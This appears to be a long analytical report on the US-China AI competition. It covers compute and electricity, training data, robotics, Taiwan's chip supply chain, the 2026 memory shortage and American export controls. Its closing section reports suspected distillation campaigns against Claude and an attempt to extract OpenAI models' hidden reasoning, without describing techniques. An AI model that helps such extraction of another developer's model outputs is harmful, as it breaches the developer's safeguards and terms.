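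Stanford HAI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of about 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and needed 29.6 gigawatts of power, including cooling and networking. That is close to New York State's peak demand. It works out to about 1.7 kilowatts per H100, so one gigawatt can run roughly 580,000 of them. With one gigawatt, a developer that had only 200,000 H100s would leave about two thirds of the power unused, while one that had a million would have to leave more than 400,000 switched off.

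American companies can buy the best chips, so they are more likely to run short of power than of chips, which explains the Trump administration's concern about the grid. Qian writes that China's main constraint is still the supply of advanced chips and memory. Cheap electricity helps Chinese companies afford to run less efficient chips. But if a chip is a third as fast, a data centre needs three times as many to do the same work, so cheap electricity doesn't solve the chip shortage.

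Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person than the United States and that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply. The per-person figure matters little, because the power a data centre needs doesn't depend on the size of the population. Spare capacity and how quickly the grid can deliver it to a particular site are more relevant, but national totals show neither. The number of data centres is also a poor measure, because a small server building counts the same as a giant campus. The United States has 5,427 and China 449, which also puts China behind Germany.

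China's electricity supply is therefore unlikely to decide the contest while chips are scarce there, but it could become much more important later. The power capacity of the world's AI data centres more than doubled in 2025, and three more doublings would take it above 230 gigawatts. If American grids could not keep up and China had enough good chips by then, its ability to build power stations quickly would be a serious advantage.

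### Does China have better data?

Qian argues that Chinese and American developers start from largely the same text, most of it Western, contrary to the common claim that China's size and surveillance system give its developers more data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and big Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside programs from collecting what their users write. Chinese companies also have little reason to share data with one another.

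Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use only 7% by late 2026. The share for later training, on specially prepared tasks and feedback, would rise from 5% to 55%. The Chinese industry that prepares such data is still young, and Chinese laboratories buy some of theirs. Surveillance footage is of little use for teaching a model to write software, although private records could still help Chinese companies with narrower products such as face recognition. Data thus seem, if anything, to be an American advantage at the moment.

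### Robots, batteries and biotechnology

China's lead is much clearer in manufacturing. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and now has about 2 million in its factories, 4.5 times as many as second-placed Japan, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). IFR adds that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial system. American installations recovered by 11% to 38,000 in 2025, but IFR estimates that China still installed about ten times as many (*US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026).

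China also has a much larger manufacturing workforce, so the United States has more robots per worker. The United States ranks eighth in the world on this measure, ahead of China, which has 166 robots per 10,000 employees, but far behind South Korea, which has 1,220. These counts include robots that use no AI, such as a programmable arm that repeats the same weld all day. The figures show that China has many factories where it could use AI, but they do not show that it already does.

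The broadest comparison across technologies is the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank. It covers 74 fields and more than 9 million papers. Asia Times reports that for 2020 to 2024, China ranked first in 66 fields, including synthetic biology, nuclear energy and computer vision, and the United States in 8, including quantum computing. Twenty years earlier, the United States ranked first in 60 of the 64 fields that ASPI then covered. The most recent update, in March 2026, found that the United States had lost more first places, and The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* describes China as moving towards monopoly in most of the fields.

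"Monopoly" is a strong word for a large share of published papers, since scientists anywhere can read them. ASPI's method can also exaggerate China's lead. As Coughter explains, the tracker counts the most-cited 10% of papers in each field, on the theory that influential research tends to produce patents and breakthroughs. Suppose Chinese researchers write 40% of the papers in a field and Americans write 15%, and the two groups' papers are equally good on average. China would then have 40% of the top tenth and the United States 15%, so China would appear far ahead even though a typical Chinese paper was no better than an American one. Producing more good papers is a strength, but it does not show that China's best work is more advanced.

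Citation habits can add to the effect, because more of a country's papers will reach the top tenth if its researchers favour citing their compatriots more strongly than researchers elsewhere do. Counting only first places also hides how close the results were, since a country that came a close second in 66 fields would get no credit for them. In AI, China leads in citations but not in models, which shows that a lead in papers need not bring a lead in products.

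These doubts do not apply to batteries and electric cars, because China makes and sells most of the world's supply of both. Biotechnology falls in between. A lead in synthetic biology papers may well produce new drugs and materials, but that takes years of trials and a company able to make and sell them.

### Which advantages could change the AI lead soon?

Of these inputs, money could change the lead in models most quickly. A developer can raise money and spend it on rented compute within months, as long as chips are available. A fall in investment would therefore hurt American companies well within two years, and they have much more to lose than Chinese ones. Power connections for American data centres matter on a similar timescale, because companies need them to switch on chips they have already bought. Specialised training data can also improve a model within months, as can experienced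 researchers, who take their knowledge with them when they change employer. A few departures could therefore matter more than thousands of new graduates.

Papers, patents and student numbers take closer to a decade to have an effect. A talented student who stays in China this year may need five years to finish a doctorate and several more to lead important work. China's factories will affect how much the country gains from AI, and perhaps who builds the best robots, long before they affect who has the best language model. China's electricity could matter sooner, but only if the chip shortage ends.

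Recursive self-improvement could change these timescales. If AI systems take over much of AI research, compute will become more valuable and new graduates less so. The collapse in arrivals might then do less damage to the American lead in AI than it would have in the past, while still weakening the many other fields that depend on human scientists.

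## How much does American AI depend on Taiwan, South Korea and Japan?

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, but they rely on Taiwan to manufacture the chips, on South Korea for most of the memory used with them, and on Japan for many of the materials and machines needed to make both. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, now makes some of them in Arizona, but it plans to keep most of its newest capacity elsewhere until at least 2030. Losing access to Taiwanese chips for a year could set American AI developers back by about as much time as they currently lead China.

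### From an American design to an American data centre

Nvidia's Rubin processor is made in a typical way. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends TSMC the patterns for the chip's many layers of microscopic switches and wires, and TSMC prints them onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers. A machine, usually from Japan's Tokyo Electron, coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that also comes mostly from Japanese firms. A lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer onto the wafer. A fluid washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the surface underneath or add new material to it.

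TSMC repeats this cycle for each layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), citing the OECD, reports that the whole process takes more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Production can stop if a single input is missing. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, only ASML in the Netherlands has ever made machines that print with it.

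The processor does arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make HBM by thinning memory chips, stacking them and running tiny vertical wires through the stack. Kim (2026) reported in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* that all three supply the latest generation, HBM4, for Rubin.

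TSMC then mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) describes packaging capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI chip production. Other companies build the finished part into servers for American data centres. Nvidia has 150 suppliers in Taiwan for its Vera Rubin system alone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

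The table gives market shares for the main steps. Its sources include ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) and a report on Taiwan by Bloomberg Economics (2026). DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and HBM is a special form of it.

| Step | Share of the world market | Source |
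|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, all types, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4% | ANI |
| Capacity for the most advanced processors, 2024 | Taiwan 62% | Bloomberg Economics |
| DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, China's CXMT 9% | The Korea Times |
| HBM, mid-2026 | Micron about 15%, Samsung and SK Hynix nearly all the rest | Kim |
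| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML 100% | AI Futures Project |

Taiwan's foreign ministry puts the island's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90%, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. That figure depends on which chips count as advanced, and it doesn't cover AI processors alone. It probably understates how hard it would be to leave TSMC. Engineers fit a design to one manufacturer's process, so moving it to Samsung or Intel means redesigning and retesting the chip. Neither company has enough spare capacity to take over TSMC's orders.

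ASML's lithography machines have no substitute. Memory buyers have three suppliers, which protects them if one factory fails but not if all three suppliers run short. Lithography could also hold back AI even without a crisis. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that lithography will be the main reason growth in the world's AI compute slows from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031.

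High energy prices are unlikely to threaten chip production in Taiwan and South Korea, though an interruption of gas supplies would be far more dangerous. The war in Iran raised the price of the imported gas that both use for electricity, and Fortune (2026) reported warnings that Asia's AI industry would become more expensive to run. But Epoch AI calculated that electricity would have to cost well over ten times as much to put the factories at risk, because power makes up so little of a chip's final price. The increase at the time was about 70%.

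### Partners with ambitions of their own

Samsung sells memory to American AI companies in competition with Micron, and it competes with Intel for contracts to make other firms' chips. Tokyo Electron competes with American makers of chip equipment. Buying from an American supplier does not remove the dependence on Asia, because the supplier's factories may be there. Micron, for example, plans to get more of its memory from a new plant in Taiwan and more of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a packaging plant in Singapore, both in 2027.

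South Korea also wants models of its own. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models, with a target of matching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to drop teams at regular reviews until two remained. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, and the AI subsidiary of NCSoft, a games company. Naver had used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule that teams must develop their models independently. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced. The programme has given South Korea several capable developers, but none at the frontier.

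Japan is trying to return to advanced chipmaking through Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony and six other companies founded in 2022 with heavy government support. Rapidus is working with IBM on a 2-nanometre process (the name of a chip generation, not a measurement). It made working test transistors in July 2025 and aims to begin mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. TSMC already earned 8% of its wafer revenue from 2-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Even if Rapidus stays on schedule, it will start with a small share of the market and have to persuade customers to redesign their chips for its process.

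India started from further back. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion to give Indian researchers cheap compute and produce models for Indian languages. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 processors. Even if each one is as fast as an H100, they make up roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute. Sarvam, one of the start-ups the programme supports, released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. A separate $10 billion programme aims to create a chip industry. Its results so far are mainly in packaging and testing, including a Micron plant in Gujarat. The country's first large chip factory will make older types of chip that are unsuitable for training frontier models.

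None of these programmes is likely to take the lead in AI from the United States soon. They could give American companies more suppliers, as well as more competition for engineers, equipment and government subsidies.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage began in late 2025, when cloud companies bought memory for AI data centres faster than manufacturers could add capacity. HBM made it worse because it needs roughly three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, so switching factory lines to HBM left less memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Suppliers had almost no stock left, and ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025) reported a forecast that ordinary DRAM would cost 45% to 50% more in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before.

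In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's DRAM revenue was 214% higher than a year earlier, but its market share had fallen from 39% to 26%, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). These figures imply that DRAM makers' total revenue was about 4.7 times what it had been a year earlier. SK Hynix lost share because it had signed long-term contracts before prices peaked and because it depended most on HBM. HBM had become cheaper over the year because the older generation was losing value and HBM4 was late, while buyers of ordinary memory were bidding against one another. Samsung, which had more ordinary memory to sell, moved back into first place.

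Storage followed the same pattern. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that revenue from flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, was about five times higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter, prices rose about 16% and shipments only 6%. Japan's Kioxia has already allocated all of its 2027 output, and most new flash factories will not open until 2029 or later.

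The shortage made AI data centres more expensive, but it does not seem to have stopped companies from building them. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew by 22% in the third quarter. AI companies have mostly coped by outbidding other buyers, but the shortage also seems to be affecting chip designs. cnyes' *記憶體「三國」掀變局*, a Taiwanese report on the memory market, links to news that Nvidia had reduced the amount of HBM in its planned Rubin Ultra processor.

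American spending on AI has also helped finance a Chinese competitor, CXMT, by pushing up memory prices. CXMT's DRAM revenue in the second quarter was about eight times what it was a year earlier, and the company is planning a second factory in Beijing that would bring its capacity close to Samsung's. Apple has reportedly asked the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips. CXMT mostly sells ordinary memory, and the market research firm Counterpoint expects its market share to slip as the Korean companies deliver more HBM4. But high prices give it money to develop its own HBM, which would relieve one of the main shortages facing Chinese AI developers.

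### How much production has moved to America?

In 2020, TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production, later provided up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. TSMC raised its planned investment to $65 billion, then to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. In Phoenix on 4 December 2026, Trump put the figure at $365 billion, but AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reported that TSMC stood by $265 billion and had no timeline for spending it.

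TSMC's first Arizona factory has been making chips in volume since late 2024, on a process called N4 that is two generations behind the company's newest. The City of Phoenix says the factory's share of usable chips is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the factory is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year. AMD has shipped millions of data-centre processors from Arizona, according to World Journal's *台積電擴廠破土典禮 川普讚美國工人打造工程奇蹟*.

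TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona factory in 2025 but expects volume production of 3-nanometre chips only in the second half of 2027, after it has installed and tuned the equipment. A third factory should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. The fifth, where construction began on 4 December, has no production date. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona is also at an early stage, so wafers made there for AI processors still have to go elsewhere, mostly to Taiwan, for packaging.

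Trump credits tariffs for TSMC's investment in the US, but the Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* points out that the CHIPS Act supported the site first, and that the only factory now producing chips there dates from before his second term. The later expansion is harder to attribute. It followed tariff threats and a trade agreement in January 2026. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the agreement brings $250 billion of direct Taiwanese investment and another $250 billion for the wider supply chain. But TSMC's chief executive attributed the latest increase to demand from American customers, who were competing for every wafer the company could make. Subsidies, tariffs and demand all encouraged the investment, and the pledges are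 much larger than the output so far.

Taiwan's government limits what TSMC can move abroad. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investments abroad. Officials later described a rule that would keep overseas factories about two generations behind the best ones at home. Taiwan wants to protect its main industry, and many Taiwanese also believe that other countries are more likely to defend an island whose chips they need. TSMC is building a factory in Taichung for its next generation, A14, and expects volume production of A14 in 2028. It also plans to produce A14 in Arizona but has not announced when.

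Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that about 20% of TSMC's total capacity could be outside Taiwan by 2028, and about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips could be in the United States by 2030. That would be a real change from 2020, but well short of the half of world chipmaking that Trump expects America to have by 2029. The factories would still need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory.

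### If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long blockade and a year-long war between the United States and China. It considers both unlikely and expects that a real blockade would end much sooner.

| First-year effect | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| American GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Chinese GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Assumed tariffs or trade between the two | 50% tariffs | No trade |
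| Assumed output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |

The model assumes that factories cut their output in proportion to the chips they lose, so it may overstate the damage if companies have stockpiles. It may also understate the American loss, because it leaves out China's control of critical minerals and a possible collapse in AI investment. Estimates vary greatly with what forecasters include. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, puts the activity at risk in a blockade at just over $2 trillion, before sanctions and knock-on effects, while Bloomberg's 5.3% is closer to $6 trillion.

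GDP is a poor guide to AI, however. China would lose more of its economy than the United States in either scenario, but American developers would probably lose more new compute because they buy far more Taiwanese chips. A simple calculation gives the scale:

C = S × [1 + (g − 1)(1 − d)]

Here S is the compute American developers start with, g is how many times larger it would normally be a year later, d is the share of new chips they lose, and C is the compute they have after a year. Suppose g is 2.2, Europe 2031's estimate of current worldwide growth. If American developers lose 62% of new chips, which is Taiwan's share of advanced capacity, their compute grows to 1.46 times its starting level instead of 2.2 times, leaving them about six months behind schedule. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a speculative forum post, assumes that new supply falls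 much further, to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of normal. Compute would then barely grow, and the delay would be 10 to 11 months.

These delays are to compute. Models would still improve, because existing chips would keep working and methods would keep getting better. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training, which would protect the frontier pace for a while but slow adoption. The forum post adds that the American government might give one company its competitors' chips. A blockade of a few weeks might do little harm at the frontier, while the destruction of TSMC's factories would do harm for years. Epoch AI estimates that even a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years.

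An invasion of Taiwan would slow Chinese developers too. Huawei has relied on wafers from TSMC for many of its AI chips, and SMIC's own process is less efficient. But export controls have already forced China to prepare to do without Taiwanese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI.

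That is most plausible in a blockade, when China could keep its factories running and still import some foreign materials. A war would cut off more of those supplies, along with American chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bloomberg assumes that Chinese manufacturers would be 30% short of chips. Fighting could also close ports in South Korea and Japan. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of the 23% fall to semiconductors, so American companies could lose much of their HBM at the same time as their processors. The American lead would probably shrink, but China would not necessarily overtake the United States, which would have a much larger stock of working chips.

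China would also gain little from capturing TSMC's factories, which could not run for long without foreign parts, materials and engineers. Pham and Scholten (2026) suggest in *The Chain of Peace* that ASML's machines might help deter a war for a similar reason. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips, since China's claim to the island is much older than the AI boom. If that is right, China's dependence on foreign machines may not be enough to restrain it, and making more chips in America would reduce the damage from a war but not its likelihood.

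## Do export controls and limits on copying preserve the American lead?

American export controls have kept Chinese AI developers short of compute and have probably added some months to the American lead. Chinese companies still built strong models, partly because they could rent abroad the chips they could not buy. A November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, and American developers have become better at blocking distillation. Early reports suggest that both changes are delaying Chinese models. The changes also give Chinese companies more reason to switch to domestic chips, which could eventually make American controls less effective.

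### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which goods need an export licence. For AI chips its main yardstick is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula starts with a 2 because each step counts as two operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 54,000 for its B300.

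The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips if American technology went into them. An Nvidia chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer therefore needs an American licence. The controls also cover machines for making advanced chips, because BIS wants to limit China's ability to make such chips as well as buy them.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* recounts that Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China after the first rules in October 2022. A year after those rules, BIS tightened the limits to cover those chips too. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced its limit on how fast chips exchange data with a limit on performance density, which is processing performance relative to the chip's area. The 2023 rules also covered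 Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement with exceptions for 18 allies and partners. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had recently blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but allowed them again in July. In December it also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory.

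Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS placed on chip sales to China in January 2026. Sales could not exceed half the quantity that American customers bought for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country. By the end of May, BIS had licensed the export of nearly 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

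Few of these chips went into use in China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still found negligible deliveries in July, and by then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In August the government let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent but required both to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

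Chinese companies had been renting American chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. BIS (2026) issued a rule on such rental in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, although it had not enforced them that way. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), guidance issued on 1 December gives existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

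Chinese companies still cannot get Blackwell or Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations of chip. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the Trump administration never agreed to Blackwell sales. The table shows what Chinese companies could get in early December 2026.

| What a Chinese company wants | American position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips in China | No sales approved | The Straits Times |
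| H200 or AMD's similar MI325X in China | Possible with a licence, case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s | Financial Express |
| Rented compute abroad, up to about 757 H100s | No licence, unless a Chinese company is the data centre's main user | National Law Review |
| More rented compute abroad | Possible with a licence, case by case | VOA |
| Rented compute in the United States | Outside the new rule | National Law Review |
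| Advanced chips of its own design, made by TSMC or Samsung | Generally needs a licence; both manufacturers have paused some shipments | Korea JoongAng Daily |

The rental limit is 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that share work. Whoever sells the chips or runs the data centre must comply. A seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

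Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

The largest remaining gap is that Chinese companies can rent chips in American data centres, since a chip that stays in the country hasn't been exported. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. Whether American companies will keep renting large clusters to Chinese developers depends more on politics than on this rule.

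### Two predictions about scarcity

Supporters of the controls expect them to leave Chinese companies with less compute, so that their models are weaker and arrive later. Critics expect induced innovation, in which Chinese developers respond to scarcity by learning to do more with each chip, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

Export controls could widen the American lead until about 2028 but narrow it in the 2030s. A shortage of chips affects China's next training run, while the chip industry China builds in response takes years to develop. How much the controls help depends partly on whether a lead in the next few years matters more than one later.

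The years up to late 2026 are a poor test of denying China compute because so much American compute still reached Chinese companies. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). This is about five or six times Nvidia's annualised licensed sales to China. The forecast may include lost sales to non-Chinese customers in the affected countries, but it suggests that Chinese companies got much more American compute by renting than by buying.

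Smuggling has added to China's supply of American chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that $1 billion of banned chips had entered the country in a few months. These figures cover only one case and one short period, so the total is probably larger. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, after saying for years that there was no evidence of smuggling.

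Even with these supplies, Chinese companies have lacked enough chips to run their models. Mint described slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections in the summer of 2025, and Moonshot joked about how slow Kimi K2 was. On 16 November 2026, DeepSeek limited free use and reserved compute for paying customers. The South Korean news site OhmyNews attributes this to a lack of chips and data centres. Demand for one of DeepSeek's models had quadrupled in two months, which would strain any company, but the shortage has lasted too long for a sudden rush of users to explain all of it.

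The same shortage has pushed developers to save compute. On agent tests, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max used almost half as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt as its predecessor, and the cost per task fell by 58%. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. The shortage may also help explain why Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. Mint notes that this lets others run the models on chips the developer doesn't have.

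These savings are real, but they help China catch up only if American companies can't use the same methods. A method that halves the compute needed for a task helps a developer with a million chips as much as one with 100,000. Chinese companies publish much of their work, so competitors with more chips can adopt it. Efficiency can keep a developer close to the frontier, but to overtake the leaders it would need more chips or methods the leaders don't have.

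### Can Huawei and Alibaba replace Nvidia?

Huawei's next AI processor, the Ascend 950DT, is still far behind Nvidia's best. Tom's Hardware puts its speed at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, roughly half that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's Rubin is about 17 times as fast as the Ascend in ordinary use. Rubin also has twice as much memory, which can supply data about five times as fast.

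The gap matters more for training than for answering users. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. Training depends more on arithmetic speed, where Huawei is furthest behind. The company makes up for this by connecting more chips. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reported in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 processors outperformed a 72-processor Nvidia system on some measures. But the Huawei system used more than five times as many processors, at a time when China could not make enough of them.

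Software is another obstacle. Developers write most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and much of it has to change before it runs well on other chips. DeepSeek is moving its code to CANN, Huawei's open-source equivalent. OhmyNews reports industry talk that Huawei engineers work at DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek will start pretraining, the long first stage of training, on Huawei's 950DT chip at the end of 2026. DeepSeek also raised about 150 billion yuan this year and will reportedly spend the largest share on its own gigawatt-scale data centre.

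Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, announced on 19 November that the company was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. A new T-Head chip, three times as fast as the last one, should enter mass production in early 2027. Alibaba has not said how many chips it is using or how well they perform, so the announcement shows that the company is serious about switching to its own chips, but not that it can train a frontier model on them.

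The controls encourage China to develop its own chip industry, but they also slow that industry down. Chinese companies have relied on TSMC and Samsung to make some of the chips they design, and the November rule restricts that too. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough compute for training. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term while Chinese companies become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

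DeepSeek and Alibaba's switch to slower chips is the best evidence so far that export controls have spurred innovation in China. The companies had little commercial reason to rewrite their software for those chips while they could count on Nvidia. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of the progress that critics of the controls credit to sanctions would have happened anyway.

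### The delays of November 2026

Before the autumn of 2026, Chinese release dates gave little sign that developers were being denied chips. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, almost exactly six months apart. However, Moonshot trained on rented compute and preferred foreign providers, so its regular schedule doesn't show what Chinese developers could do without American chips.

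Cutting off that supply is a better test. Reuters reported on 26 November on the first effects, in an article also published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. One person estimated that Kimi K4 would in that case arrive around the middle of 2027.

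If a model is ℓ months behind the frontier when it comes out, and the developer replaces it after T months, its average lag over that time is

average lag = ℓ + T/2

This is because the frontier keeps moving while the model stays the same. K3 was about 5 months behind at its release, so with a replacement every 6 months Moonshot would trail by 8 months on average. With a replacement every 12 months, it would trail by 11 months on average and by 17 just before each release. Less compute could also make each new model weaker, which would increase ℓ. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would shorten the lag, and China as a whole would lose less than Moonshot because other Chinese developers release models in between.

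The evidence is still thin. It comes from anonymous sources. The estimate for Moonshot also assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows licences and small rentals. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe, though the rental limit applies there too. GLM-5.5 was late before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused the first part of its delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on better defences against distillation.

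But Chinese companies have also acted in ways that cost them money. The Information reported that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and suspended talks on other deals. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors on an earnings call that the restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow their next models in the short term. Executives rarely volunteer such news unless they expect a real effect.

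### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspected were distillation and attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI reported disrupting an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Such reasoning is valuable because it shows the steps that led to an answer, and a model that learns those steps can apply them to new problems.

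Moonshot denies that distillation explains the strength of Kimi K3. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together. Both could have contributed, since a better architecture gets more out of pretraining, while distillation mostly supplies material for the later stages of training. After reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, Reuters reporters concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's Ukrainian report *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

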